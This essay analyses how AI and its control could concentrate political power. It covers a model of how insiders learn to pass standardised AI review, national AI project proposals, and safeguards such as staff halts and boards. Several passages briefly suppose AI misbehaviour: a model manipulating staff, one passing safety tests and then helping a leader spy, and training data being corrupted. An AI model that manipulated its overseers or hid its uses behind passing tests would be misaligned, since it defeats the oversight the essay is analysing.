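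- *η* is exposure, the strength with which scale and codification together add to the risk. Good safeguards reduce it.

The sum μ0 + ηxs is the expected number of abusive moves that pass review and last long enough to do damage, and *p* is the chance of at least one. The formula multiplies scale by codification because a wider system has more places to attempt abuse, and standardisation makes a method that worked in one place more likely to work elsewhere. The table uses invented values, with μ0 = 0.05 throughout.

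| Case | x | s | η | μ0 + ηxs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, loosely standardised review | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.11 | about 10% |
| Extensive, highly standardised review | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.77 | about 54% |
| The same, with exposure halved | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | about 34% |

These probabilities apply only if an autocrat takes office. If each leader independently has a 5 per cent chance of being an autocrat, the chance that at least one of ten leaders succeeds in this way is about 5 per cent in the first case and 24 per cent in the second.

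A government can reduce this exposure with three kinds of safeguard. It can limit how many versions of a proposal political appointees may submit. It can separate the people who review proposals from those who carry them out, so that a plan does not take effect as soon as it passes a test. It can also speed up appeals, so that an abusive decision does less damage before someone reverses it. Peterson expects agencies to expand their use of AI much faster than governments add safeguards, because safeguards need laws, staff and independent authority.

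### When more codification does harm

Codification has two opposite effects, so more of it can be protective at first and harmful later. If *F0* is the chance that open abuse succeeds, the total chance of failure under an autocrat is:

F = 1 − (1 − F0) × exp(−(μ0 + ηxs))

Raising *s* makes open abuse harder, which lowers *F0*, but it also increases the abuse that passes review. More codification is harmful when (1 − *F0*) × *ηx* exceeds the rate at which *F0* falls. This is more likely in a large system, because *x* is high, and in one that already keeps good records, because there is less open abuse left to deter.

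In another invented example, codification first lowers the total chance of failure and then raises it. Let F0 = 0.6 × exp(−3s), so that open abuse would succeed 60 per cent of the time with no codification and much less often as codification increases. μ0 stays at 0.05 and η at 1, and AI review covers 80 per cent of decisions. The total chance of failure is about 62 per cent when *s* is 0. It falls to about 43 per cent when *s* is 0.35, then rises to about 56 per cent when *s* is 0.9, which is still slightly better than no codification. If AI review covered only 20 per cent of decisions, more codification would keep lowering the chance of failure until *s* reached about 0.75.

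A government may be unable to stop expanding AI review at the best point. In the model, as it sends more decisions through AI review, it runs short of people to examine the doubtful cases, so it has to settle more of them by fixed rules. A later government that sees the danger may reverse only some of these changes, because by then the procedures are part of everyday services and expensive to rebuild.

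Peterson distinguishes auditability, which helps outsiders see what officials did, from standardisation, which helps insiders predict what will pass review. In the model, auditability only reduces the risk, while standardisation only increases it. The problem arises when reforms add both. An agency could keep detailed records for judges and legislators while limiting how much feedback political appointees get from the review system.

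A leader whose law-following AI agents refuse illegal orders can use each refusal to improve the next version of the order. If only he sees the refusals, he learns from them where the limits are. If the agents also report them to an independent inspector, a long series of rejected drafts becomes evidence of what he was trying to do. The inspector would still need protection from dismissal, which US inspectors general lacked in practice in 2025.

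Nobody has yet tested this theoretical model against what governments have done. Its central claim, that standardised review helps insiders find abuses that will pass it, is an assumption built into the formula. Clearer rules could also settle many doubtful cases and leave less room for abuse, which Peterson accepts could weaken or remove the harmful effect of codification. The comparison with human officials is uncertain too, since a leader can also learn which of them are compliant.

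Peterson makes predictions that researchers could test. He predicts that after a change of government, actions that pass review but cause public controversy will be more common in agencies with extensive, standardised AI review. The effect should be strongest where political appointees can resubmit proposals quickly, and weaker where AI only gives advice. The memoranda on civilian AI use already require American agencies to list their AI uses, which would give researchers a starting point. Researchers would also need records of rejected drafts, which a leader abusing the system would have strong reason to withhold.

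## Proposals for government ownership or a single national AI project

Who controls AI matters more as AI takes over the work of officials who could refuse an order. Some people want the government to own shares in the companies that build AI. Others want a national AI project, which would combine a country's frontier AI development in one programme under government direction. Under such a project, the head of government would control the country's most capable models, with no domestic rival.

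### Aschenbrenner's Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. "The Project", Part IV of his *Situational Awareness*, describes an arrangement short of formal nationalisation, in which the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as Boeing does for the Pentagon. Congress would supply trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

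Aschenbrenner thinks it reckless to let a chief executive command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. An executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need his employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the structures that AI companies designed to restrain their leaders "collapsed the first time they were tested".

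This argument is incomplete because AI could automate the state as well as the company. If AI can replace the engineers who might stop a chief executive, it can also replace the officers and officials who might refuse a president's orders or enforce a court's ruling against him.

Aschenbrenner wants the project "regardless of the Administration", so he accepts whichever leader the voters choose. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials and that Congress should know about the project. Officials kept the details of the Manhattan Project even from Vice President Truman until he became president. But Aschenbrenner admits that almost no one has worked out how the checks would work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) later devoted a section to the chain of command.

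So far, the politics has not gone as Aschenbrenner expected, though some of his deadlines run to 2028. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project.

### Nationalisation and public shares

Some of the people who would lose control under nationalisation have considered it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought it unlikely, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Ackerman, who wants full nationalisation, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He objects to a bill drafted by Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously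 injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Nationalisation would let a president set that threshold, who could raise it or keep it secret.

Politicians have mostly discussed having the government own shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants it to own half of each large one. On 5 June 2026, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would make Americans partners "in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund. Anthropic is not taking part, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants every leading AI company to give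 5 per cent of its shares.

OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, so a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $70 billion. That stake would not let the government outvote the other shareholders. With half of the ordinary votes, the government could block any decision that needed a majority, and with more than half it could choose the board.

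Formal votes matter less when a president can influence who runs a company, because that gives him considerable control even before the government owns any shares. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Days later he announced the government's stake in Intel, which he said he had suggested to Tan. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, the White House also played an "instrumental role" in reinstating Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, after a series of scandals. Trump was then considering a stake in Nvidia too.

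The next president would inherit the government's stakes in AI suppliers. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former official at Biden's FTC, who calls them "an important point of leverage for a future president of either party". Other former Biden officials suggested that a Democrat could use Trump's precedent to press gun and oil companies. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at Cato, told CBS News that the administration had built its portfolio without Congress's approval. Congress has therefore had little chance to limit what later presidents may do with it. Daleep Singh, another former Biden official, wants a fund accountable to Congress. Such a fund would bring rules but also make public ownership permanent, which Cato opposes.

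Ownership also gives every later government a financial reason to favour some companies. DeHaven compares this to a referee with a stake in the teams. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if it delayed an unsafe OpenAI model, and might gain if it delayed one of Anthropic's.

The administration is divided. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that he hoped the administration would neither nationalise AI companies nor buy stakes in them, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives.

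### Safeguards inside a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national AI project in the United States safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Under her plan, technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing effort, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time needed to alert the president from nine and a half hours to less than one.

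Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff would have to justify the halt within about an hour. If the threat was credible, the project's board would hear of it a few hours later and decide whether to resume the run. The president could also order an immediate halt, but the plan doesn't give him the power to order a restart.

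The civilian board would vote at four points in a model's development: before the main training run, after it, before staff use the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to more systems or computing power. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

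Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting staff who disagree with a safety decision take it to a panel outside their chain of command. A representative could speak for them so that they stay anonymous. The idea comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews such objections. She also wants the law to protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking up would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. To be protected at present, contractors must report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute.

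A determined president could get round most of these safeguards, though some would take him longer than others.

| Safeguard | How a president could get round it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports | Restrict who sees them, as Bush did with his wiretapping programme | A statute that names recipients in Congress |
| Halts ordered by staff | Replace the staff, or the colleague who carries out the halt | The halt takes effect before he can intervene |
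| Board approval | Dismiss members under the *Slaughter* ruling | A statute that forbids training without a supermajority, even if seats are empty |
| Protected dissent | Ignore the panel, or search for the dissenter | Anonymity, and a right to go to Congress |
| Special inspector general | Dismiss the inspector | Audits by an office that answers to Congress |
| Plan for an internal coup | Command the people who would carry it out | A role for Congress and the courts |

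The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is already an office of the kind in the fifth row. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a single 15-year term, so *Slaughter* is much less of a threat to it than to an inspector general. The office could report an abuse but could not stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that it has the expertise to audit a frontier AI project, though Congress could pay for more.

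The larger weakness is that most of the safeguards address accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse confines the board as far as possible to technical safety, partly to stop it from becoming too powerful, and leaves strategic uses of AI to others in government. A model that reliably obeyed the president could pass every test and then help him spy on his opponents, and the board would have no authority to intervene. She acknowledges that the concentration of power is a serious risk but puts it outside the scope of her paper. Her design would work best against a hasty or overconfident leader. To restrain a dishonest one, it would need a second board, or a court, with power over how the government uses finished models.

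### One project or several

Three arguments favour a national project. Voters can replace a president but not a chief executive. A government may protect model weights better than a company. A single project would not have to race domestic competitors, so it could pause to deal with a danger without losing business.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts parts of this but concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to notice each other's misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models to stay in business, so the rest of society gets AI nearly as capable as the developers' own. A single project would face neither pressure and would be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project far more closely than five. Its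 designers could write rules to replace competition, such as a duty to sell access, but a later leader could drop them.

Forethought is undecided about whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend, but foreign spies would have more reason to attack it. The government could instead help or require several companies to protect themselves. Regulation could also reduce reckless racing between companies.

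Forethought stresses that it is very uncertain. Its conclusion rests partly on its estimate that the chance of AI escaping human control with disastrous results is below 10 per cent, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater has more reason to want a single project that can slow down, even if that concentrates power somewhat.

The right number of projects also depends on which harm is most likely. If each leader has a 5 per cent chance of being unfit at any given time, the chance that at least one of five company heads is unfit is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95^5), against 5 per cent for one national project. Having more developers therefore increases the danger of harms that one could cause alone, such as releasing a model that helps people make a deadly virus, but reduces the danger of a seizure of power, because a usurper would have to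 overcome the other four and the government. The five companies are not wholly independent, since a president could pressure all of them at once.

Adam Thierer raises a different objection to nationalisation in his commentary for the R Street Institute. He opposes both the "hard" kind, in which the government owns the companies outright, and the "soft" kind, which works through shares or profit-sharing. He argues that officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and that innovation would suffer. That may be right, but it would be just as true under an excellent president, so it has little bearing on leadership risk. His preferred alternative, broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, is more relevant because a leader would find these harder to aim at a single company than a shareholding or an order.

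### Company leaders

Without a national project, the heads of a few companies would keep the power to decide how frontier AI develops. During a public question session in early 2026, someone asked Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department an AGI if it built one. She said no, adding, "We control which models we deploy," according to Slashdot. OpenAI's leaders would therefore choose who got it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that whoever first builds AGI might choose to share power with others, but need not. This applies to a president in control of a national project as well as to the heads of a company.

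Boards have the formal power to dismiss chief executives. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a legal duty to the company's charitable mission rather than to its investors, dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. This is presumably the collapse Aschenbrenner had in mind. The employees showed they could block an order from the top, but they used that power to protect the chief executive from the board that was supposed to check him.

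Boards at some other companies could not do even this much. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of them at Google's parent company. None of them has a fixed term, and they can pass their shares on. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares can choose most of the board, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers.

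Company leaders therefore face weaker internal checks than an American president, who faces elections, a legislature and a two-term limit. The external checks on company leaders are much stronger. A chief executive who breaks the law may face prosecutors and regulators and lose customers, while a president appoints the prosecutors. This advantage of private control lasts only while the state is stronger than the companies and willing to act against them, and it is smaller where the president and a chief executive are allies.

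### What the public thinks

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, about 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The two questions concern different tasks, so the small gap does not show that people prefer companies. Pew did not ask whether the government should own or command AI, which would give it much more power than regulating AI would.

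Opinion also seems to depend on who is in office, probably because many people answer survey questions about government and AI with the current president in mind. In spring 2025, a few months after Trump's return, Pew asked people whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More than half of Republicans said yes, compared with little more than a third of Democrats. Majority support for state control under one president could easily disappear under the next, after the law establishing that control had taken effect.

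### The rival state

Supporters of a national project often argue that China will otherwise build superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough for the United States to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Forethought doubts that centralising development would produce such a lead. Pooling the companies' chips would speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competition would slow it, and China might respond by pooling its own chips.

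Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a national project would be dangerous in itself. Satellites would easily spot a vast compound in the American desert, and China would try to stop the United States from gaining permanent dominance. It could corrupt the training data, attack the cooling systems or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the site. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter both countries from trying to gain a monopoly, much as nuclear weapons deter a first strike.

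That kind of deterrence also carries a leadership risk. Hendrycks and colleagues say it works only between rational actors, so it might fail under a leader who was drunk, delusional or desperate to stay in office. It also requires each side to judge the other's intentions correctly, which is harder when one person can suddenly change them.

Even if China is close behind, the argument supports better security and steady funding more than giving a leader unchecked control. A board that took two days to approve a training run would cause little delay in a race that lasts for years. The argument is still politically powerful because a leader can describe almost any check as helping the enemy.

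In China, almost nobody outside the leadership can enforce limits on state control of AI. The Communist Party can direct AI companies without owning them. Firms with at least three party members are supposed to have a party branch, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots that could influence opinion and submit them for a security assessment. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. That is more formal influence than the United States received for 10 per cent of Intel.

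The limits on China's leader proved easy to remove. The 1982 constitution allowed a president only two consecutive terms. In February 2018 the Communist Party proposed deleting that clause, and two weeks later the national legislature agreed by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi Jinping began a third term as president in 2023. The presidency matters less than his posts as head of the party and of its military commission. Those posts never had a formal term limit, only a custom of handing over after about ten years, which Xi broke in 2022.

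Xi has no designated successor, and China has no fixed procedure for choosing one. Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, one faction arrested its main rivals, including his widow. If something similar happened again, the winner would gain control of China's AI, and foreign governments might not know for some time who had won. The United States avoids this particular danger because the vice president takes over at once when a president dies.

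These differences are a good reason to prefer that the United States lead in AI. But the preference depends on American leaders having to obey courts, face voters and leave office, so removing those limits to win the race would be self-defeating.

### Between one project and no control

Forethought suggests several arrangements between full centralisation and a free market. In one, a national project would do only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. In another, several companies would keep building frontier models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. The first option leaves the best model with the government, so the risk depends largely on how far the shared models lag behind it. The second would let a president who controlled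 the central body approve his friends' models and delay everyone else's.

The legislature and the courts could also have frontier AI of their own. Congress could use its own budget to buy computing power for its staff and auditors, and could require any national project to give them the same models that the president's officials use. Congress would do better to hold its own copies, because officials could otherwise withhold the newest model or cut off access. More copies would mean more chances of theft, which is a real drawback for the most dangerous models.

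If several countries controlled the system jointly, one of the keys would be outside the president's control. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, before the attack on Hiroshima. But the agreement was secret and did not last long after Roosevelt's death. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of it, passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. Congress would have been less likely to overlook a treaty that the Senate had approved, though a president might still have withdrawn from it. Allies would have more secure control if they kept part of the system themselves, such as some of the data centres or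 a share of the access keys.

Congress could instead forbid particular uses of AI. A statute could bar the government from using AI to search Americans' data in bulk without a warrant, or from ordering armed systems to act inside the country. It would apply equally to one national project and to five companies, and it would not depend on commission members keeping their jobs. People outside the executive would have to be able to enforce it, for instance by suing. Since victims of secret surveillance can rarely prove that it happened, the statute would also need to require that the system's logs be sent to a court or to Congress's auditors.
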